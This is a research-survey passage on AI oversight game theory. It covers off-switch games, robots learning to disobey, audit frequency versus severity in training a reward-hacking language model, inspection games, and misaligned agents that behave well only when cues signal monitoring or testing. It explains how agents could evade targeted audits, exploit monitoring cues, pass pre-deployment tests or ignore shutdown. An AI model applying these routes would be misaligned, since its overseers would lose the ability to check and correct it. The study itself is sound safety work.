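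Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. They show that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Waiting beats acting when

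P(bad) × P(veto | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(veto | good) × average gain

The left side is the harm that justified vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit that mistaken vetoes prevent. Waiting must also be better than switching off, which is the harder of the two conditions to meet when the robot expects the action to be bad.

This version separates missed vetoes from mistaken ones. If the overseer never vetoes a good action, a robot that expects the action to be good gains from waiting even if the overseer misses most of the bad ones. But the more bad actions the overseer misses, the fewer good ones the overseer can veto before the robot stops gaining from waiting. For the robot at 95%, that limit is 6.6% of good actions if the overseer catches every bad one, and 3.3% if the overseer catches only half.

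People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β = 2, the human in the example wrongly vetoes 12% of good actions and approves 8% of bad ones. If the robot is 60% sure the action is good, waiting for this person is worth 1.96, far more than acting. If it is 95% sure, waiting is worth 3.33, less than the 3.55 from acting. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

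If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how steeply the probability of approval rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if corrections were independent of U. The other term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

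Predictability lowers the gain. If the human almost always gives the same answer, the slope is close to zero and the robot learns little by asking. So an overseer who applies a clear, well-known rule may get the robot to behave well but give it little reason to keep consulting anyone.

The robot also benefits from asking only if the human's judgement adds more points than asking loses. For the robot that is 95% sure, even a perfect human's judgement adds only 0.25 points, so a delay that loses 0.3 points would be enough to make it act alone.

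### Robots that learn to stop deferring

A designer could try to preserve deference by keeping the robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that this makes the robot less useful. The average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty lowered the payoff more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

A robot with realistic uncertainty, however, becomes less uncertain as it learns from its overseer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human values, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, even if the human ordered a different one. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot takes the action the human ordered. In the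 simulations, each situation offered ten actions with ten features each, and hidden weights on the features determined how good each action was.

The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model eventually earns more reward than one that always obeys, and the gap is larger for humans who make more mistakes. The robot also learns more slowly from these humans, because their orders are noisier evidence.

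*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this behaviour is desirable. It is desirable if the robot's model is right, because refusing to obey then benefits the human on average. But overseers often want an off switch because the model may be wrong, and they would most need to correct a robot that has stopped obeying.

Milli and colleagues tested one such error by giving the robot the wrong set of features. When its model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than necessary but still learned to do well. When the model lacked features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

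They also propose a trial period. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds while checking whether each order fits its model. This works with a robot that adopts whichever weights fit the orders best, because such a robot should agree with almost any first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Like the fading interventions used to train robot arms, this schedule puts most of the human control at the start, but here the control ends only if the robot passes a test.

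### Errors the robot cannot detect

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such remedies don't go far enough. (Assistance games developed from CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The human knows which value is correct. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54.

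The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the human, because both of its figures are higher than 1. It does harm in 5% of all cases, at an average loss of 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy available to the human gives a positive result on average. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because in the robot's model the action is never bad. Human error is then the only explanation for a veto, so no number of vetoes will change the robot's preference.

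Wiring the robot to obey the shutdown command makes the result positive again. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 point from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if there is a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Utility indifference, which compensates the robot for lost reward, works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward and fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

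The trial period can fail as well. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and performs the bad one whenever it tries to do either. During the trial, it sees the human repeatedly choose what looks like the same action, so its predictions appear perfect. After the trial, it repeats the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would pass the trial and then ignore every command to shut down.

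Carey shows by example that such failures are possible but does not estimate how common they are. Milli and colleagues also found that a wrong model can make a robot too disobedient, so they disagree with Carey mostly about the remedy. They would improve the model and have the robot test it. Carey would add a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The system would have some incentive to keep this module. Carey thinks such a system could be described within an assistance game but does not construct one.

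*Human Control* (2023) supports the case for strict obedience with a worst-case theorem. If an agent has any chance of continuing after the human tells it to stop, its behaviour is worse than shutting down in some version of the situation where the human is still vigilant. Milli and colleagues instead average over the goals the human might have, and assume the robot assigns those goals the correct probabilities. A designer can accept some disobedience if they trust those probabilities, but not if they want protection against any possible error.

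### When the human knows less than the machine

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the shared goal and the rational human. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

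| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. For versions 1.0 and 2.0 respectively, the payoffs are 3 and −1 with legacy code and 0 and 5 with modern code, an average of 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do without another way to communicate.

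An observer would see an assistant bypass its user half of the time and do slight harm in half of those cases. The assistant would appear to be avoiding oversight, even though it has exactly the user's goals and the user makes no mistakes. An experiment on vetoes that counted unapproved actions as resistance would therefore need to check what the assistant and the user each knew.

Letting the assistant tell the user what type of code it has would solve this problem. The user could then approve both good combinations and refuse both bad ones, for an average of 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. When the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

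Partly closing the information gap between the user and the assistant can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the full number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without permission, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra information lets the user make a finer choice about one type of code, provided that the request reveals which type it is. Giving the assistant less information, or allowing it a limited number of messages, can also reduce deference. In some games, allowing one more message makes an assistant that always asked almost never ask.

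These are constructed examples, so they don't show how often better information would reduce deference in practice. The model also covers only one decision and assumes human feedback is free. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing earlier that the original results depend on free feedback.

### Asking and overseeing over many steps

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the problem to repeated decisions. An AI with a fixed policy proposes an action at every step. A separate layer, which can learn, chooses whether to "play" (carry out the proposal) or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee":

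| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposal goes ahead | The human can approve it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can't stop an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate what makes an agent defer voluntarily.

Their main theorem says that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the switch doesn't make the human worse off. It requires two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ records what either side gains by changing its own policy. Each side's value can then be written as Φ plus an extra term that only the other side's policy affects:

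V(AI) = Φ + a term that depends on the human's policy

V(human) = Φ + a term that depends on the AI's policy

When the AI switches to playing, its own extra term stays the same, so any gain it makes equals the rise in Φ. The human gets the same rise plus any change in the human's extra term. The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's extra term does not fall when the AI asks less. This rules out a human who has some separate reason to benefit from being asked.

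Giving both sides the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the theorem almost trivial, because whatever helps one side helps the other by definition. The hard part is then writing a reward that includes everything the human cares about. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with separate rewards, in which the human can correct the system only by shutting it down. In that version, they assume the human values the outcome of each proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. This excludes an AI that overrates its own proposals, which is a common reason to want a veto.

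A weaker guarantee applies when rewards are only partly shared. If each side's private reward is at most κ per step, an AI that gains by playing reduces the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid with lava, where each side had its own penalty for asking or overseeing. With their κ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99, the bound is 200 points, four times the penalty for entering the lava. The agents learned to avoid the lava completely, but the bound is too loose to explain why.

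For a more realistic test, they turned 144 scenarios about AI assistants into short sequences of decisions. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't make clear which emails count as invitations. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-30B learned to play the AI and the human, and both received the same reward. Asking and overseeing each reduced the reward by 3 points, and a harmful action reduced it by between 18 and 50.

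Across ten training runs, the average score on 30 unseen scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. At the start, the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw at about 85% of risky steps and between 40% and 50% of safe ones. By the end, the AI asked at 99.2% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%, so both learned mainly to stop checking at safe steps. The runs differed most in how often the AI asked unnecessarily, which ranged from 0% to 19.3% of safe steps.

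These runs provide limited evidence about vetoes. The prompts already included instructions for the AI to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and for the simulated human to oversee in the same circumstances. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, the step was always safe, so the AI never met a careless overseer. It also didn't have to infer anyone's goals, because harm appeared directly in its reward.

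The rules also allow a bad outcome that did not occur in these runs, in which the AI always plays and the human always trusts. If only the AI switched to asking, or only the human switched to overseeing, the switch would lose 3 points and change nothing else. Neither side can do better alone, so this is an equilibrium even at the most dangerous step. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium exists when a safe policy exists, but learners of this kind are guaranteed only to reach some equilibrium.

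The smart-lock scenario shows roughly how much attention is needed to avoid this trap. Acting alone on the guest list has an 80% chance of losing 40 points, an expected loss of 32. If we ignore the chance that oversight ends the task early, asking is worthwhile when the human oversees more than 3/32 of the time, or about 9%. Both models started far above that level. An overseer whose attention lapsed for long enough could teach the AI to stop asking, and would then get no requests that might show anything had changed.

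### Requests as signals

In the Oversight Game, both sides know everything about the situation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the human knows how much each outcome matters, and only the AI knows whether its proposal is dangerous. The game is a contextual bandit, which means that an action in one round doesn't change the physical situation in the next, although both sides can learn from what happened.

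Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show a broken bracket, so the grasp will probably topple the stack. The operator can't see the damage. For an operator who cares about such accidents, the grasp is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a fault at 30%. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator is inclined to let the robot continue.

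The outcome depends on how the operator interprets a request. The robot loses 100 points by asking, and it thinks there is an even chance that the operator would want to stop a dangerous grasp. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, the operator can infer the danger from a request. Asking then has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points whenever there is a fault. But if the operator treats the request as routine, the estimate stays at 49 and the operator lets the grasp proceed. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead and the stack falls.

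An operator who ignores the signal would step in only if the chance of a fault seemed higher than 430/1,270, or about 34%. Below that level, the operator doesn't veto, even though the robot knows about the harm and a veto would prevent it. Tong calls this region a slab of avoidable harm. The robot and the operator share a goal and each acts sensibly given what the other does, so a low veto rate here doesn't show whether the robot's actions are safe.

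Repetition can solve the problem in two ways. The operator can learn from accidents, and in this example every outcome of a dangerous grasp is suspicious enough to raise the estimate above 34% after one round. That round loses 840 points on average. Alternatively, the robot can ask now so that the operator takes its next request seriously. Tong proves that this can be better than never asking when the robot is sure to be ignored in the current round. In the warehouse, however, asking would only lose points, because the operator learns the same thing from the accident. Asking in advance is more useful when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace. Tong does not compare the two methods in general or work out the best combination, and the paper contains no experiments.

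Requests are informative only if they are reasonably rare, and the limit can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose faults affect 5% of grasps and the robot reports every one, but also asks about some safe grasps. The operator should still step in on request as long as the robot asks about no more than roughly one safe grasp in ten. Above that rate, the chance of a fault given a request is below 34%, and the operator does better on average to let the robot proceed every time it asks, even when the shelf is broken.

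## Frequent mild penalties against rare severe ones

An overseer with limited time can check many actions and penalise misconduct lightly, or check a few and penalise it heavily. In the small model, a penalty of 50 points that comes one time in fifty deters misconduct exactly as much as a penalty of 5 points that comes one time in five, because the expected penalty (the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty) is 1 point in both cases. The rare penalty needs only a tenth of the checks, so an overseer who is short of time has an obvious reason to prefer it.

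### Becker's prediction

The economist Gary Becker worked out when this trade is possible. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as a gamble. If Y is the offender's income from the offence, f the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the value the person places on an amount, the offence is worth

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, raising the probability of punishment by 10% deters exactly as much as raising its size by 10%. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the punishment, and someone who enjoys risk responds more to its probability. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think probability matters more. If they are right, the theory implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

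In a later lecture, Becker concluded that a state can spend less on catching criminals and keep the expected punishment unchanged by making punishments harsher. He cautioned that criminals who like risk would be less deterred and that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

An agent trained to maximise expected return has a risk-neutral objective, so in theory frequent mild penalties and rare severe ones deter it equally if the expected penalty is the same. If the frequent mild ones work better in practice, the reason must be how the agent learns.

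### Evidence from people and animals

Research on crime mostly supports Nagin's conclusion, in *Deterrence*, that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court fines. Much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not measurably fall at 18, when punishments become much harsher. California's law on third offences did have some effect. People who faced 25 years or more for another serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group who did not.

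Nagin infers that lengthening a short prison sentence deters some crime, while lengthening a long one deters little or none. One proposed reason that certainty of punishment matters is that an arrest damages a person's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever the sentence. A model in training has no standing of this kind to lose, so we can learn little about AI agents from this part of the evidence.

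Animal experiments offer a looser analogy. In *Fixed-Ratio Punishment*, Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963) rewarded hungry animals with food for a response and punished every nth response. This suppressed the behaviour more slowly and less completely than punishing every response. The animals did not exploit the regular pattern by slowing down only as the next punishment approached. At first they responded faster and faster between punishments, and later they settled at a steady, reduced rate. This comparison does not test Becker's prediction, because the rarer punishments were not proportionally stronger.

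### An audit experiment with language models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to a direct test on AI. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts how good an answer is. Reward models make mistakes that training can exploit. This one favoured confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in at least 97% of test questions.

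The misconduct here is earning a higher score than the answer deserves. To measure it, the researchers treated the average score from two larger, more reliable reward models as the answer's true quality. They call the amount by which the ordinary score exceeds that average "rent". Both scores are in standard deviations, so one can be subtracted from the other.

During training, a program audited each answer with probability p. Answers it did not audit kept their ordinary score. An audited answer received

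true quality − F·max(0, rent − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that only a tenth of answers exceeded before this training began. If an answer's rent was half a unit above the tolerance, an audit with F = 50 subtracted 25 points and one with F = 5 subtracted 2.5.

In the three main conditions, p·F was always 1. Each condition had three runs of 600 training steps. Two judge models then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after training.

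| Condition | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate against the starting model | Share of the score gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Corrected score, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| True quality only | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

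(A negative share in the last column means that true quality rose more than the ordinary score did.)

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. The researchers decided before the experiment that an interval above zero would support the view that certainty matters more than severity. Rare, severe audits barely improved on having no audits.

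Most of the rise came between 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% added only half a point, which is small compared with the differences between runs at 5%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that 2% was too rare than that 20% is better than 5%.

The results in the last column are more favourable to Becker. Rare, severe audits cut the share of rent from 41% to 20%, almost the same reduction as the intermediate ones achieved. They deterred the conduct they penalised, but the model mostly gave up undeserved score without writing much better answers. The judges' verdict is the more independent measure, because audits put the true-quality score into the training reward, but it measures the quality of the answers and not the amount of misconduct. Whether severity can replace frequency depends partly on whether the overseer wants to improve the answers or reduce misconduct.

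### Why rare fines taught less

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. Their trainer, like GRPO, scores each answer by comparing its reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Without audits, the lowest score was −1.3. It fell to −7.5 with frequent, mild audits and −28.7 with rare, severe ones, so a few fined answers dominated each update.

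The fine becomes noisier as audits become rarer. For an answer whose rent is one unit above the tolerance, the average fine is 1 point in all three conditions, but its variance, p(1 − p)F², is 4 at an audit rate of 20%, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. Each training step used 512 answers, so at 2% only about ten of them carried any information about audits. The noise would average out with enough training, but in a run of limited length, even an agent with a risk-neutral objective can learn less from rare penalties.

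Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would remove the extreme values, but it would probably make severity even less useful. A single heavily penalized answer in a group of eight would get a weight of about −2.6, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 50 would then affect the model's training little more than a penalty of 5, and it would occur a tenth as often. This follows from the formula, but Wang and colleagues used a method without that division.

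More frequent audits also give the model more accurate scores, which could improve its answers even if the fines did nothing. To check this, the researchers audited 5% of answers and corrected their scores without fining the model. The win rate rose by 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points when the same audits included fines. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. But they ran this control only at 5%, so we don't know how much of the improvement at 20% came from more accurate scores.

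### Random and targeted audits

An overseer can also choose which actions to check. In the targeted condition, the program audited an answer when its ordinary score exceeded its score from a differently built reward model by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers set this threshold to select 5% of the starting model's answers. As training changed the model, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

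Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%. That was 2.3 points above random audits at 5%, but the difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from −1.0 to 5.3), and the targeted program also performed more audits. Per thousand audits, the two methods raised the win rate by about the same amount, 0.26 points for targeted audits and 0.28 for random audits at 5%. Random audits at 20% raised it by only 0.08 points per thousand, so most of the extra audits added very little.

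Another advantage of random audits is that a model can't make one less likely by changing its answer. A targeted audit follows a rule, so a model may learn to give answers that fall just short of triggering it. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method economists use to count how many people report incomes just below a tax threshold. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only a weak sign of evasion. The overall audit rate rose, so the model was not escaping audits on a large scale. The model also had no cue that revealed in advance whether an audit would come. Such a cue would have made evasion much easier.

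### From audits to vetoes

The experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, English prompts and automatic judges. Its audits changed rewards but blocked nothing, and the model had no way to disable them. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with vetoes, varying how often a person refuses while adjusting the penalty for each refusal to keep the expected penalty constant.

Frequency probably matters more for vetoes than for audits, because a veto also prevents harm. If an agent proposes a thousand dangerous actions, an overseer who checks 2% of them stops about 20, and one who checks 20% stops about 200. A larger penalty doesn't stop the unchecked actions the agent takes before it has learned to avoid them.

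Discounting also limits how severe a veto can be when the penalty is lost time. Suppose a stopped agent loses a point per step and discounts each later step by 1%. A ten-step stop then takes away 9.6 points. An overseer who cuts checks from 20% to 2% needs a loss ten times as large to keep the same expected penalty, which requires a stop of about 310 steps, not 100. No stop can take away more than 100 points, so below a check rate of about 1.9%, even a permanent shutdown is too small a penalty to make up for the rarer checks. This resembles Nagin's finding about long sentences, though here the only cause is discounting.

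The overseer could instead add a numerical penalty, but a large one can make training collapse into useless answers, as it did in some of Wong and colleagues' runs.

The lowest workable check rate also depends on how long the misconduct lasts. An agent that misbehaves for 100 steps in a row, with a 1% chance of being stopped at each step, has a 63% chance of being stopped, which helps explain why Pronovost and colleagues' lander coped so well with missed stops. A 1% check rate is far too low for an agent that can do its damage in a single command.

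### When the overseer also chooses

So far we have assumed a fixed check rate, but a person who finds nothing wrong for weeks may stop checking. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an inspector and a potential violator each respond to what the other does.

In the small model, an agent that misbehaves gains g and loses L if the overseer checks. The overseer checks with probability p, and the agent misbehaves with probability x. A check takes k points' worth of the overseer's effort, and catching misconduct is worth B points. Checking an agent that has behaved well may do a further m points of damage, for example by delaying good work.

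1. The agent misbehaves if g is greater than p·L, and behaves if it is smaller.
2. The overseer checks if x·B is greater than k + (1 − x)·m, and otherwise doesn't.
3. If the agent always behaved, the overseer would stop checking, and the agent would then misbehave. If it always misbehaved, the overseer would always check, and the agent would then behave. Neither can settle on a fixed choice.
4. The only equilibrium is a pair of probabilities at which both are indifferent:

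p = g/L

x = (k + m)/(B + m)

The penalty L appears only in the formula for the check rate. With g = 2, raising L from 10 to 20 halves the check rate from 20% to 10% and leaves the rate of misconduct where it was. The heavier penalty makes the overseer's life easier without making the agent behave any better. The following examples start from k = 1, B = 10 and m = 0:

| Change | Check rate | Misconduct rate |
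|---|---|---|
| None (L = 10) | 20% | 10% |
| Penalty doubled (L = 20) | 10% | 10% |
| Checks made half as expensive (k = 0.5) | 20% | 5% |
| Catches worth twice as much (B = 20) | 20% | 5% |
| Checks on good work do damage (m = 2) | 20% | 25% |

Less misconduct requires a change in the overseer's incentives, through cheaper checks, more valuable catches or less damage to good work.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this game to a model that solves problems and another that audits it. They note that when people played the game in laboratories, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. The equilibrium is also a poor guide to what learning agents will do, because they do not generally converge to it. They may cycle instead, with misconduct rising after checks fall and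 falling after checks rise.

The result changes when the overseer can commit to a check rate in advance. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that announces how often it will audit benefit claims and then keeps to that rate. They prove that larger penalties or cheaper audits can only help such an agency. In the example above, an overseer committed to checking slightly more than 20% of actions would deter all misconduct, and doubling the penalty would lower the necessary rate to slightly more than 10%. The program in Wang and colleagues' experiment was also committed, since it audited at the same rate however well the model behaved. Severe penalties are therefore a better substitute for frequent checks when a fixed rule determines the checks than when a person decides each day whether to check.

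Mistaken verdicts weaken deterrence, as in the small model, so they raise the required check rate. Agarwal and colleagues show that p must equal g divided by the product of L and the verdict's accuracy. If a check condemns 80% of bad actions and 20% of good ones, its accuracy is the difference, 0.6, and the required rate rises from 20% to 33%. With an accuracy below 0.2, even checking every action isn't enough to deter bad ones at L = 10.

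Errors can also distort the auditor's incentives. An auditor that earns points for every negative verdict is rewarded for mistaken ones too. If checks wrongly fail 20% of good work and the only deduction is 1 point per check, then with a reward of more than 5 points per negative verdict, the auditor gains on average by checking an agent that always behaves well. The game then settles into a state where the agent always behaves well, the auditor always checks, and a fifth of the good work is penalized.

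### Training an auditor alongside the agent

When an agent behaves well, its overseer loses the reason to check it. Agarwal and colleagues built a training method around this problem, using two copies of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as a solver and an auditor. The solver either wrote a program for a coding problem or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail or declined to write one. Standard tests for each coding problem showed whether the program was correct.

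In each of 80 rounds, the researchers trained the solver and then the auditor. Between rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the pair, favouring those that had recently led to good outcomes. It scored a correct program with no false alarm as 1, a wrong program that the auditor caught as 0.5, a refusal to answer as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and an undetected error as −1.

One of the comparison runs kept the default rewards throughout, and after 46 rounds its auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the inspection game, because a more competent solver leaves less for an auditor to find. This can't be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's answers were still wrong programs at the end. The default rewards also encouraged the auditor to decline, because an auditor that declined never lost points, while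 one that wrote an invalid test lost 2 and one that missed a bug lost 0.15. When the auditor didn't test, the solver had no reason to decline either, because an undetected wrong program earned it 0.1, the same as declining.

The controller did much better by its own measure, the share of answers that were wrong programs. That share fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with the controller, but ended at 59.8% with the default rewards, 60.8% with simple right-or-wrong rewards and 62.2% when the solver trained alone. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the share was 56.8% with the controller and 84.0% with the simple rewards.

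Much of this improvement came from declining to answer, and on the separate problems the solver got fewer right overall than the solver trained with simple rewards. But it tended to decline problems it was more likely to fail. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 86% of the validation problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all validation problems.

The results don't show that the improvement came from changing the rewards over time. The controller used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical. Some of the sets rewarded the solver more for declining or penalised undetected errors, which none of the fixed comparisons did. Rotating through the sets in random order or keeping one of the stricter sets throughout might have worked as well. Each method also had only one run. The experiment doesn't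 isolate the effect of the check rate, because the researchers varied the rewards and let the auditor adjust its behaviour in response.

They also propose, but do not test, a way to stop oversight from fading. The auditor would send every answer it suspects to a judge, who could be a person. The judge would also review a random share of the other answers, chosen after the solver and the auditor had finished, and neither could tell which ones would be reviewed. Both would lose reward when this review exposed an error, so the auditor could no longer avoid losses by staying silent. The share needed depends on how many bad answers the auditor flags. With g = 2, L = 10 and an accurate judge, an auditor that flags at least a fifth of bad answers and no good ones deters the solver without any random review. If the auditor flags nothing, the random review must cover a fifth of all answers to deter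 it.

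## What agents learn when they can tell they are being watched

Random checks deter an agent only if it can't tell when they will happen. In one of the gridworlds, a coin toss decided whether a supervisor was present, and the agent could see the result. Even a much less reliable cue can undo deterrence.

### The effect of a partial cue

This example uses the small model again, with a temptation of g = 2 and a loss of L = 10. The overseer checks 30% of actions, stops every bad one among them and never stops a good one. A bad action then gains the agent 2 points but loses it 3 on average, so the agent avoids bad actions. Now suppose the agent notices a cue that appears in 90% of the checked cases and 10% of the unchecked ones.

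1. The cue appears in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all cases.
2. When the cue appears, the chance of a check is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, and the agent behaves.
3. When the cue is absent, the chance of a check is 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%. The expected loss is then only 0.45 points, so the agent misbehaves.

The agent complies in 90% of checked cases and 10% of unchecked ones. The oversight gap, which is compliance when monitored minus compliance when unmonitored, is therefore 80 percentage points. The agent misbehaves in 66% of all cases, but an overseer who treated the checks as a random sample would estimate 10%.

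To restore deterrence without removing the cue, the overseer would have to check 69% of actions or raise L to 44. At a 30% check rate, even a weaker cue, one that appears in 64% of checked cases and is absent in 64% of unchecked ones, makes misconduct worthwhile when the cue is absent. It may be easier to make the cue uninformative. If the overseer also produced it in at least 83% of unchecked cases, the agent would have no reason to misbehave with or without it. Overseers can't assume there is no cue, since the timing of audits can leak without their knowledge.

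### Making tests look like real use

Developers have a similar problem before they release a model, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse this as a game. A developer must decide whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned. The developer can't restrict or punish the AI once it is deployed, but can test it first and refuse to deploy it. The payoffs are:

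| Outcome | Developer and aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, takes the good action | G | −1 |
| Deployed, takes the bad action | −1 | R |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

If a misaligned AI can tell tests from real use, it takes the good action in every test and the bad one afterwards, so testing is useless. Chen and colleagues model a developer who can hide the difference. The developer can run the AI many times from the same starting memory, so the AI may understand the whole procedure without knowing whether its current task is a test. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Because the AI can't tell the two apart, it takes the good action with the same probability γ in every test and in real use.

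For example, suppose the developer runs N tests and deploys only an AI that takes the good action in all of them. A misaligned AI's expected payoff is the chance of passing multiplied by the payoff from deployment:

γ^N · [R·(1 − γ) − γ]

This is highest when

γ = N·R / [(N + 1)·(R + 1)]

With R = 3 and a single test, the misaligned AI's best strategy is to take the good action 37.5% of the time, which is also its chance of passing. With ten tests, it takes the good action 68% of the time but passes all ten only about 2% of the time. More tests therefore make it behave better and also make it more likely to reveal that it is misaligned.

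Deploying a misaligned AI can be worthwhile. The developer breaks even if the AI takes the good action with probability 1/(G + 1), and the misaligned AI gains from deployment as long as it takes the good action with probability below R/(R + 1). With G = 2 and R = 3, these limits are 33% and 75%, and both sides gain between them. With R = 0.4, the misaligned AI's limit falls to 29%, below the developer's 33%, so the developer can only try to screen it out. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who commits in advance to enough tests and a fixed deployment rule can get arbitrarily close to the best result in either case.

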